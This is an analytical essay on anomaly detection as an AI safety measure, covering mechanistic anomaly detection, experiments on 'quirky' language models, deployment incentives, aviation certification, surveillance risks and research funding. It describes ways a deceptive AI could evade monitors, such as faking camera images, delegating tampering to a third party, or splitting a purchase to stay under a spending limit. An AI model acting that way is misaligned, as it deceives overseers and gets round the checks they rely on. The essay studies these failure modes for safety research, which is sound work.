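Suppose a robber arrives with a drill that appears in no trusted case, and the AI system guarding the vault stops the robber with a defence it has never used before. The diamond stays in the vault, and the cameras show it accurately. If the normal reason is defined narrowly, this success counts as an anomaly, and the owner gets a false alarm whenever robbers change their tools. If it is defined broadly, a deceptive model might never trigger an alarm. Such a model behaved well in training because that helped it gain power, so if it later turns on its owner to gain power, it is acting for the same reason as before. A definition between these two may work,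 but there is no strong argument that one must exist.

One proposal relies on the fact that tampering usually has to be complete to work. Suppose an AI system plans to fake the pictures on two cameras watching a diamond in a vault. If half of its actions are removed from the plan, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence might let a robber take the diamond, but both cameras would show that it was gone. So a predicted disagreement between the cameras would be a sign of tampering.

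This test is clever but has at least two weaknesses. The AI system could hire someone else to do all the tampering, so that its plan contains a single action that the test can't usefully split in half. The test could also raise a false alarm if the robber attacks the cameras, because removing half of the system's honest defence would leave one camera protected and the other showing a fake picture.

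Researchers at ARC often study an easier problem called safe distillation, which avoids the question of what is normal. Developers train a fast model to give the same answers as a slow, trusted one, but they worry that the fast model will behave well only during training. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to find these cases without running the slow model.

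This should be possible in principle, since the fast model must contain most of the information needed to predict the slow one's answers, but that information is hard to find. In chess, the trusted model could be an exhaustive search of every possible continuation, and the fast model could be a neural network that recognises good positions. They may often choose the same move, but the network's calculations don't obviously correspond to the steps of the search. Finding the information would be even harder if the trusted model used web searches or consulted people, because the two models' agreement would then depend on facts outside both of them.

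### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tested simpler versions that look for statistical oddities inside a model instead of explaining its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

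The detectors learned from the model's internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. An earlier version of the test, from 2024, used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, one standard detector did the same or worse on every task except modular addition.

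The table shows the best average results among detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test cases before scoring them. The last two columns separate questions where the faulty rule and Alice give the same answer from those where they differ.

| Model | Detector | AUROC (%) | Same answer (%) | Different answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | 79.1 | 80.6 | 76.6 |
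| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | 93.6 | 92.6 | 96.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Likelihood ratio | 82.8 | 84.6 | 80.0 |

The quantum entropy score combines the Mahalanobis distance with a search for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. It did well on Mistral but much worse on Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every detector's AUROC was below 80% and many were close to chance.

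Switching detectors didn't help much, since a task that was hard for one was usually hard for the others. A probe inspired by a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a trigger, was much less effective here than in that study. This may be because a model that follows a faulty rule differs internally from one that is trying to deceive, or because the probe here was trained on misconceptions instead of deception.

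The similar scores in the last two columns show that these detectors respond to an unusual way of reaching an answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. The method should do this, but it means that some correct detections will involve no harm and will add to the alarms that someone has to check.

The test conditions were also quite favourable. Detectors that analyse a batch of test cases before scoring them can learn from the anomalies in it, and anomalies were common in these tests. There would be much less to learn from if only 100 in 10 million requests were anomalous. These detectors also can't stop the first failure, because they have to wait for a batch. Detectors that scored each case separately were suited to stopping a first failure but did slightly worse. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably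 need better detectors and better tests.

### Whether this is separate from understanding models

The statistical version fits the original argument well because researchers can develop it on finished models, with tools such as the Mahalanobis distance, without knowing how the models work. But its results are inconsistent, and since it doesn't use explanations, those results provide little evidence for or against Christiano's more ambitious proposal.

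His version depends on explaining why a model behaves as it does, and finding that explanation is most of the work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview from ARC, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while researchers try to understand why models perform well on their training data. The writer, speaking only for himself, thinks a working method would cure deceptive alignment. He adds that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how the method would work.

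For now, then, the ambitious version is an application of research on understanding models, not a separate line of work. The claim that detection adds little to capabilities rests mainly on research with fixed models and better scores, so research on understanding models needs its own defence. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote defends it on the grounds that it had not yet helped anyone make models more capable. The post makes an exception for a broader sense of "understanding" that includes scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size and data. That exception may apply here, because a full explanation of why a model performs well could plausibly help someone build a better one.

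### Detection that comes too late

A correct alarm is useless if it comes after the damage. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote includes an extreme version of this objection, that by the time something is going wrong, "we are already dead". Its reply is that research can increase the time between the warning and the harm.

The reply is convincing when harm develops slowly, as in an outbreak of a new disease, but less so for AI agents, which can act in seconds. For agents, it matters most whether the detector reviews an action before or after the agent takes it. A detector that holds back each flagged action can prevent the harm, but in the invented example it would also hold back about 100,000 ordinary requests. A detector that only records flags for later review avoids these delays but can't prevent the harm the first time it happens.

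Later review can also be slow. Suppose a company's AI agent buys supplies and is not allowed to spend more than $1,000 on one order. A job calls for $2,700 worth of cable, so the agent places three orders of $900. If staff review flagged actions once a month, the cable may arrive weeks before anyone looks at the orders.

A detector that checked each order before the agent placed it could stop the purchase only if it flagged the orders, and a $900 order for cable looks ordinary. Working around a restriction is hard to flag in general, because agents routinely find other ways to finish a task when files are missing or commands fail. Bypassing a prohibition may get a similar anomaly score to getting past one of these obstacles.

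The company could instead take away the agent's ability to place orders and have a person place them. That would prevent this kind of overspending whether or not a detector would have noticed it, though it would also make the agent less useful. Detection protects people from a hazard without removing it, which is another objection in the post that Hendrycks co-wrote. A detector might reveal that a model is deceptive, but it wouldn't make the model honest. According to the post, protective measures are less desirable than preventive ones for other high-risk technologies.

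Protection and prevention overlap somewhat, because developers can learn from what a detector finds. Christiano suggests shutting down a model that triggers an alarm and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm, which could prevent the same failure next time. He acknowledges that this might not be enough if people depend on the system so heavily that even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if they can't tell what the model should have done in the flagged case and so have nothing to train it on.

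## Whether better detectors lower risk or bring deployment forward

Even a detector that raises alarms in time may not make the world safer overall. A company that trusts its detector may release a system sooner or give it riskier work, and a government may use the same methods to pick out citizens who behave unusually. The argument's fifth premise is that earlier deployment and harmful uses do not cancel the benefit.

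### Critch's objection and Christiano's reply

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored research fields by how much they help prevent human extinction and similar disasters. Critch gave one out of ten to OOD robustness, defined there as avoiding the risks that arise when a system's surroundings change significantly. This field is broader than anomaly detection, since it includes teaching a model to label the night-time cat correctly as well as building a detector that flags it.

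Critch expected progress in the field mostly to help companies deploy more AI products faster. He also thought its researchers rarely think about how society works, and so miss the consequences of what they help build.

Paul Christiano, who later proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, questioned the first point in a comment. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. If so, research that improves reliability brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities, for example by releasing a system when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough. The released system would then keep some of the added reliability but be a little slower.

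Critch replied that he did assume something close to a fixed level. He thinks reliability matters so much in real release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

In an invented example, a system's reliability is the percentage of tasks it completes without a dangerous failure. Reliability starts at 90 and rises by one point a year. Usefulness, measured on a separate scale, starts at 50 and also rises by one point a year. A research breakthrough adds two points of reliability at the start. The last column counts dangerous failures from release until reliability reaches 100, assuming the system does 1,000 tasks a year.

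| Condition for release | Breakthrough | Year of release | Reliability at release | Usefulness at release | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 95 | No | 5 | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Reliability of 95 | Yes | 3 | 95 | 53 | 150 |
| Reliability + usefulness of 150 | No | 5 | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Reliability + usefulness of 150 | Yes | 4 | 96 | 54 | 100 |

With the fixed threshold, the breakthrough doesn't change the number of failures. They start two years earlier, though people also get two more years of use from the system. With the combined condition, release comes one year earlier and the system is one point more reliable, which prevents a third of the failures.

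Counting failures leaves out the harm from losing time to prepare. In the same post, Critch argued in a discussion of AI alignment that faster deployment of powerful AI gives society less time to agree on international treaties about its use. In the fixed-threshold example, the breakthrough does harm if governments would have used those two years well. If they would have wasted them, it does little harm but doesn't make the system safer.

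Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data on real release decisions. Christiano suspected that they disagreed because they had different views of how large the various risks were. He described the basic task of OOD robustness as checking that a system will keep a property after release when developers can only test for it during training. He wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it in training. If those people are right, a score of one out of ten for OOD robustness looks too low.

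Critch gave the field four out of ten for educational value, but he did not advise researchers to avoid it and opposed any attempt to censor it. One of his reasons is that it may help answer whether an AI operation will stay safe at scale. If people carry out an operation a million times, each one has to be about 99.99994% safe for a 55% chance that nothing goes wrong. A developer who has seen 1,000 safe operations in a controlled setting might still not know whether the next million will be safe, especially if the setting keeps changing.

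He also expected companies to do much of this research anyway, because they can't sell products that fail in new surroundings. On his scale, the field's neglect falls from five out of ten in 2015 to one out of ten in 2030. This weakens both the case for funding more of the research and the worry that it will bring deployment forward. If companies will solve the problem anyway, one more outside researcher has little effect on product reliability or release dates.

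### What changes when the gain comes from a detector

The example assumes that the detector adds two points of reliability without reducing usefulness, but a detector usually makes a system more reliable by stopping it on some tasks. Suppose it adds two points of reliability and removes one point of usefulness. Under the combined condition, the system starts at 92 + 49 = 141, so it is released after four and a half years, with a reliability of 96.5. If the detector removes two points of usefulness, the release stays at year 5 and the system keeps the full gain in reliability. The developer then has no commercial reason to install the detector, though, because the total is the same with or without it. Under Critch's condition, the loss of usefulness doesn't affect the release date, which still moves to year 3.

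Some customers prefer a system that declines unfamiliar questions. The detector may make the system more useful to them, which would bring the release forward under the combined condition as well.

An improvement also has to show up in the developer's tests before it can affect the release date. Suppose one task in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the system fails dangerously on half of these. A perfect detector would raise reliability by only 0.05 percentage points. If reliability is rising by one percentage point a year, that would bring release forward by less than three weeks, even though the prevented failures may be the worst ones. By contrast, a method that lets a camera system work at night could make the product usable for another half of the day. Critch's objection therefore seems weaker for detecting rare anomalies than for OOD robustness in general.

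Better detectors bring deployment forward where rare situations are the main obstacle to release. Driverless cars are probably an example, because a car that copes with ordinary traffic must still handle rare hazards, such as a sofa on the motorway. A detector that reliably recognised such hazards and stopped the car safely could bring the car's release forward by years.

### Competition between developers

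A company can also respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains this with Robert Trager and colleagues' model of the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) that companies face when they compete to build a new technology. People who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets may take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the protection. Competition can make this effect much stronger.

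For example, suppose two companies can each build an AI system with a performance of 60 and a 4% risk of disaster. A new detector cuts the risk to 2% at that performance, or lets them reach a performance of 70 at the original 4% risk. If one company chooses 70, the other may lose its customers by staying at 60. Both could end up at 70, with the same 4% risk as before the detector. In practice, the extra performance might come from letting an AI agent change live computer systems without asking anyone first.

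A safety gain does lower risk if companies are already so close to the limit of what they can build that higher performance would be too expensive, because they can't convert the gain into performance. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies have already pushed performance as far as they can. If companies are holding back for the sake of safety, a small gain may only encourage them to hold back less. A large enough gain still helps, because companies eventually reach the limit and can't convert the rest into performance.

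In an extreme case of the model, a safety gain can raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that a safety gain encourages companies to invent ways past the performance limit. The model shows that competition could cancel the benefit of a detector, but not how often this happens.

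In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls a related problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a strong incentive to deploy it. Krueger imagines a company that can make a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths, but the company bears almost none of this harm.

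A detector could increase risk if it makes an untrustworthy system just good enough to sell. For example, a company might not release an agent that sometimes deletes customers' files, but might release it with a detector that catches most of the deletions. If the agent also has rarer and more serious faults that the detector misses, the public is worse off than if the company had waited.

### Approval of aircraft and road vehicles

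Aviation resembles Critch's model more than most industries do, because aircraft makers need official approval for their designs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes certification as showing that a product meets requirements intended to ensure "an acceptable level of safety". In a 2025 proposal on AI, EASA expected its new rules to maintain the current level of safety and benefit innovation and efficiency. If safety stays at that level, better safety methods mainly allow new products.

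Anomaly detection is a recognised part of this process. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, list two points of certification guidance: supervising environmental conditions during operation, and checking whether those conditions match the training distribution. *CoDANN II*, a study by EASA and Daedalean, a developer of AI for aircraft, also includes OOD detection in its safety assessment. These documents prepare for approvals and do not record any. EASA's *Concept Paper*, for instance, sets out objectives that the agency expects to be necessary for approving machine learning that assists or works alongside people, but it is not yet definitive guidance.

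An experiment on runway detection shows what a monitor might contribute. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in pictures taken during landing, and designed three monitors to run in sequence:

1. The first checks whether the aircraft is within the declared operating conditions, such as being no more than three nautical miles from the runway and rolled no more than ten degrees to either side.
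2. The second compares the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and number of edges with the training pictures. If any of the four is extreme, it rejects the picture.
3. The third looks at the network's internal features after it has found a runway and checks whether they resemble those from earlier correct detections.

The first monitor can't detect a fogged or blurred camera if the aircraft's position is normal, which is one reason for having the others. The second has to be set carefully because false alarms from its four checks add up. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of normal pictures, and the checks were independent, together they would reject about 3.9%.

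Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the errors it catches (the safety gain), the errors it misses (the residual hazard) and the pictures it rejects that the network got right (the availability cost). Suppose the network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 pictures, and the monitor catches 30 of those errors and misses 20. If it also rejects 40 of the other 950 pictures, the system is unavailable for 40 pictures that it would have handled correctly.

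A better monitor could also let a worse network into service. Suppose a regulator accepts at most 20 missed errors per 1,000 pictures. With a monitor that catches 60% of errors, the network can be wrong on at most 50 of those pictures. With one that catches 80%, it can be wrong on 100. The aircraft maker could then seek approval for a network that makes twice as many errors, and passengers would be no safer.

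But the maker has other requirements to meet. A monitor that rejects too many good pictures would keep handing the landing back to the pilot, and airlines might not buy the system. So a product can face both a fixed safety threshold and the kind of weighing that Christiano described, and the effect of a better detector depends on which requirement the product meets last. In the earlier example, suppose release requires a reliability of 95 and, separately, a usefulness of 55, which the system reaches in year 5. Two extra points of reliability don't change the date, and the system enters service with a reliability of 97. If the system starts with a usefulness of 60 instead, reliability is the only requirement left to meet, and the breakthrough brings release forward to year 3 with no gain in reliability at release.

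Approval also requires evidence that the detector itself works, so a research result takes longer to lead to an earlier release. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a landing system's internal representation contains the features it needs to make a prediction, and reports which ones are missing. Before a regulator could rely on the monitor, developers would still have to specify which features each task requires and test whether those features stay the same when the network is retrained.

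Developers of autonomous vehicles and robots usually seek approval with a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues write that a safety case needs approval before deployment, and that the frequency and accuracy of OOD detection can count towards a decision that the software is ready for release. They recommend setting a numerical target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

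Their review also describes effects that neither release model includes. If a detector shows that the training data cover some conditions poorly, engineers can narrow the conditions in which the system may operate. For example, a delivery robot might be approved only for dry pavements, and a better detector could later justify adding wet ones. The robot would then be used more widely at a similar level of safety, without changing the date of its first release.

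Detectors also remain useful after approval. A safety case rests on assumptions about operating conditions, which can become false when a city changes its road layout or a sensor wears out. A detector can reveal the change so the developer can retrain the system and revise the safety case. Even if a detector only brought release forward at first, it could prevent accidents later.

Aviation and autonomous vehicles therefore provide some support for Critch's model, but they differ from the systems that worried him most. A regulator can measure errors per 1,000 landings and ground an aircraft that turns out to be unsafe. With a very powerful AI system, there may be no agreed measure of the worst risks and no second chance. And where a company rather than a regulator sets the threshold, the company can lower it when a rival gets ahead.

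### Release decisions at AI developers

Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly set their own conditions for release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that safer designs will have some drawbacks, such as higher cost, lower speed or weaker reasoning. It recommends measuring these drawbacks in conditions close to real use and looking for ways to reduce them. This is closer to Christiano's picture of weighing several qualities, but it is weak evidence because the advice is about choosing between designs. A company could follow it and still wait for a fixed level of reliability before release.

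Some releases depend on safeguards that detect dangerous use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore added stricter protections, including classifiers trained to recognise and block conversations about such weapons. Anthropic's policy requires stricter protections before it releases a model with that ability, so progress on these classifiers can bring a release forward.

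However, these classifiers look for a known kind of misuse and are not anomaly detectors. A better anomaly detector would probably not have changed the release date. This slightly supports the fifth premise, since a company can't use a detector to meet a release condition that doesn't require one. But it also gives the company less reason to install one. If developers start to count anomaly detectors towards their release conditions, they will probably use more of them, and Critch's objection will become stronger.

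### Surveillance and protection

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch argues that no field of technical research is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote lists the related criticism that anomaly detection makes totalitarianism more feasible.

A government with records of its citizens' movements, payments and messages could fit an anomaly detector to ordinary behaviour and investigate anyone who differs from it. The detector wouldn't need examples of opposition, so it could pick out forms of protest that the police had never seen. The same ability to detect unfamiliar behaviour makes anomaly detectors attractive for safety.

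Better detectors would reduce the police work needed for this kind of surveillance. In a city of five million, a detector that flags 1% of people produces 50,000 suspects. If the police spend 20 hours on each, they need a million hours, or about 500 officers working full-time for a year. With a detector that finds the same dissidents while flagging only 0.1% of people, they would need about 50 officers.

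A repressive government may not need such accuracy, though. A hospital that gets too many false alarms will ignore its detector, but a government may be content to frighten innocent people, who might then avoid doing anything unusual. Detectors too crude for protection could therefore already be good enough for repression. If so, further research would help the protective uses more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

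The protective uses include biology and computer security. Researchers have built detectors that flag genetic sequences from species absent from their training data, which might help hospitals notice an engineered pathogen before doctors recognise the disease. Security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's networks for intruders, already rely on detection as a main defence. The post also expresses the hope that detectors could one day give early warning of "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

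Protection and surveillance can be hard to separate even within one organisation. Suppose someone logs in to an employee's account at three in the morning and downloads 20,000 files. The detector correctly flags this as unusual. The person may be an employee stealing the files, an intruder using a stolen password, or an employee collecting evidence of fraud for a regulator. The anomaly score is the same in each case, so whether the detector protects people depends on who receives the alarm and what they are allowed to do about it.

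Making detectors robust to adversaries has the same double effect. A detector that intruders can't fool by imitating normal network traffic improves security, but an equally robust detector of unusual behaviour would make it harder for dissidents to hide by acting normally. Slow progress on adversarial robustness therefore limits surveillance as well as safety.

How much a piece of research adds to surveillance probably depends on how general it is, as does its effect on capabilities. A detector tuned to one image classifier is unlikely to help a government analyse phone records, but a general measure of novelty might. Research on detecting strange activity inside an AI agent could also aid surveillance. The police can't read a person's internal activity in the same way, but a language model can turn people's private messages into embeddings, and the methods that flag an unusual embedding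 work on those too.

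## How funders and regulators have treated anomaly detection

Funders and regulators must make decisions about anomaly detection before anyone knows whether it will lead to earlier deployment or strengthen surveillance. A funder can treat it as a separate research target by setting money aside for it, or by writing programme rules that favour safety gains over capability gains. A regulator can require companies to make anomalies detectable, which gives the companies a reason to pay for the research themselves.

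### Ratings and expert surveys

The 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote scores research areas from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as how much risk substantial progress would remove, neglectedness as how underexplored a problem is, and tractability as how much progress extra resources would bring. The table gives the post's scores for anomaly detection and some other areas.

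| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI that avoids gaining unnecessary power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding hidden behaviour planted in a model | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The post gave anomaly detection the top score for importance because it bears on many different dangers. Nearly every area in the table got that score, so the ratings differ mostly in neglectedness. Anomaly detection got a two for neglectedness because many researchers already worked on it after years of community building, though the field was still small next to adversarial robustness. The most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.

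Citations are only a rough guide to how crowded a field is, because they build up over years and don't show how many people work on a problem now. The post also described detection against adversaries and detection for text as more neglected than the rest of the field. The rating for text is probably the most out of date, since language models have become major commercial products. Work on adding detectors to already trained image classifiers looks fairly crowded by now, as Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 such detectors in 2026.

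*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides newer ratings of importance and tractability, but not neglectedness. The researchers divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew from one to five. A high importance score meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. A high tractability score meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

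Anomaly detection was not one of the 105 areas. The table shows some of the areas closest to it, with their ranks among the 76 that received enough ratings.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| 33 | Continuous monitoring and threat detection | 3.86 | 3.71 | 7 |
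| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

The high rank for agent monitoring is encouraging, and the nine raters agreed unusually closely. But experts who favour monitoring don't necessarily favour anomaly scores, because developers can also monitor an agent with fixed rules or with a second model that reads its actions. The survey names anomaly detection in its description of threat detection, but as a way to catch intruders and disloyal staff. Some respondents also noted that agent monitoring overlaps with surveillance, and suggested that funders should favour monitoring outside direct government control.

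The middle ranks mean very little. Only four people rated uncertainty quantification. If one of them had given it one more point on each question, its promise score would have risen from 14.06 to 16, moving it from 35th place to joint 19th. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, 53 of whom took part, and treat the results as only a rough indication.

### A rule that selects for safety gains

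The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came close to making differential progress a condition for funding. NSF ran its 2023 call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It wanted researchers to monitor systems for anomalous behaviour and prepare for "unknown unknowns". Its list of undesirable behaviour included unjustified confidence on OOD inputs and the competent pursuit of unintended objectives, the failure seen in CoinRun.

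NSF refused to consider proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on metrics unrelated to safety. It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example. Of the four hypothetical methods compared earlier, this rule would exclude method B, which improved detection only as much as its higher accuracy predicted.

Method C would probably qualify, even though it made the model ten points more accurate, because it also improved detection well beyond the trend. Applicants had to describe their system's components, their reasoning, a safety plan and a way of validating it, but they didn't have to report any effect on general capabilities. So the rule favoured safety gains that ordinary progress wouldn't bring, but it didn't limit capabilities externalities. A funder who also wanted to limit these could ask applicants to measure their method's effects on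 both safety and general capabilities.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. It may have considered that a matter for other programmes, but this left out the kind of detection that ordinary progress seems least likely to produce.

The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two rounds. In the first, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was specifically about detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A Princeton project aimed to monitor robots and self-driving cars and intervene when necessary, which combines detection with a fallback. Most of the others were about safe reinforcement learning, stress tests or mathematical guarantees. No project could receive more than $1.5 million, so the Wisconsin project got at most about 14% of the first round. OOD detection was a small part of the programme, even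 though the rules suited it.

### Paying for novelty detection to get better agents

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already funded novelty detection for a different reason. Its *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) invited proposals for AI systems that could keep working when their assumptions about the world stopped being true. In one example, sevens suddenly become wild while an agent is playing poker, and the agent should notice the change and then play well under the new rule.

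This programme is partly about advancing capabilities. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) describes a $1.2 million award to teams at the University of Southern California and Purdue, and quotes one of the researchers as saying they are "laying the foundation for future generations of AI". UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* reports another award, of $1.6 million over three and a half years, to researchers at Irvine. Each award exceeded the $800,000 limit on NSF's smaller type of project.

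Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, look back on the programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. (One of them, Ted Senator, was the DARPA manager named in the original announcement.) The programme measured detection and response separately. For detection, it recorded how often an agent noticed a change, how long it took and how often it raised a false alarm. One of the main measures of response was

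Performance of the new agent after the change / performance of an ordinary agent before the change

Suppose an ordinary agent wins 80% of its games before the rules change, and the new agent wins 60% afterwards. The new agent scores 0.75. An agent that noticed the change at once and stopped to ask for help would score zero because it would win no games. It would still do well on the detection measures, and stopping could be the right response for a safety programme.

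Holder and colleagues concluded that an agent's response did not directly depend on how accurately it detected novelty. Some agents coped without detecting the change because their way of playing didn't rely on what had changed. Identifying the type of change didn't help agents adapt much either. These findings are some evidence for the premise that detection research adds little to capabilities, and the people running the programme had every reason to want the opposite result. The evidence is limited because the tests mostly used games and image or activity recognition, and agents in other settings might depend more on detecting the change.

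SAIL-ON may have done more for safety through its test methods. DARPA kept the ten teams that designed agents apart from the six that designed the tests, so the agent teams didn't know which changes their agents would face. This separation avoids a common weakness of detection research, in which the people who build a detector also choose the anomalies for testing it. Each agent also had to work in several domains. However, Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tests make results harder for outside reviewers to check.

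### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor its operation, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to override its output or stop it. These oversight requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

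The Act doesn't require an automatic anomaly detector, so a company might comply by giving staff good logs, a clear display and some training. Article 14 doesn't define an anomaly or set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate. It seems to cover more than OOD inputs. If a hiring system suddenly began to reject every applicant from one university, that would be unexpected performance even if each application looked ordinary.

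The duty is not yet in force. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 by leaving the system largely unchanged, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

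Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped researchers would have simple, reliable detection methods ready when regulators needed them, but in the EU the legal duty came first. The amendment lists the late arrival of harmonised standards, the technical documents companies can follow to show they comply, among the reasons for the delay. Those standards cover many duties besides oversight, so the delay doesn't show that detection methods in particular weren't ready. Still, whoever writes a standard for detection will have to decide which anomalies the tests should include.

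Article 14 is also poorly suited to the dangers that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika most. It applies to systems based on their use, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Requiring that a recruiter can spot odd results is very different from having an "AI watchdog" that gives early warning of a rogue system.

### What a grant adds

A grant is worth the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a detection project would prevent ten accidents a year. Funding it now prevents 20 accidents if a car maker would otherwise do the same work two years later, and 100 if nobody else would do it for ten years.

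Customers notice common failures, so companies have good reasons to pay for detectors that prevent them. Article 14 will give some companies a legal reason too. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect a problem to be neglected if solving it doesn't suit companies' short-term incentives, or mainly helps with rare disasters or the distant future. These are sensible reasons to expect too little private funding, but they aren't evidence of how much companies spend on detection.

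The strongest case for public funding is probably for shared tests. A company that builds a careful set of anomalies helps its competitors as much as itself, and would find it hard to charge for the benefit. Existing tests need improvement, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found many mislabelled images in the popular ImageNet sets. SAIL-ON showed that a public agency can organise tests that designers don't see in advance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which summarises a 2026 agenda written with the research organisation RAND, lists shared resources and assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities and reports that the field lacks common tools of this kind. That agenda covers AI security in general, so it supports building shared tools more than it supports anomaly detection.

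There is also a good case for work on capabilities that nobody expected a model to have. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards, which gives it less reason to search thoroughly for such capabilities. They add that companies, including Anthropic, do some of this work anyway. More people rated this area than any other in the survey, and it scored well for tractability. But one concern among respondents was that finding capabilities researchers already suspect may be feasible, while finding unexpected ones could be much harder. Anomaly detection is meant for the unexpected ones, so the tractability score may be too optimistic for it.

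Whether companies will fund detection against adversaries depends on who suffers from an attack. A bank loses its own money to fraud, so it will pay to detect new kinds. A developer has less to gain from catching an attack that would mostly harm outsiders, especially a rare one that would barely affect its test results. The 2022 post called this part of the field more neglected, and NSF's exclusion denied it one obvious source of money. However, progress has been slow, and the survey's four raters gave the related problem of adversarial robustness only 3.00 for tractability. Funding this work could therefore achieve little even if companies do neglect it.

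Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar difficulty. Its ambitious version has no obvious product, so companies may not pay for it. The nearest area in the survey, eliciting latent knowledge, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues think such problems probably need larger programmes lasting many years. A two-year grant might pay for better experiments on the simpler statistical version, but it probably wouldn't produce the explanations that Christiano's proposal needs.

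Public money probably does the least good when it pays for another post-hoc anomaly score for image classifiers. Many researchers already work on these scores, larger pretrained models have outperformed specialised methods before, and a company that needs a detector can try the published ones on its own system.
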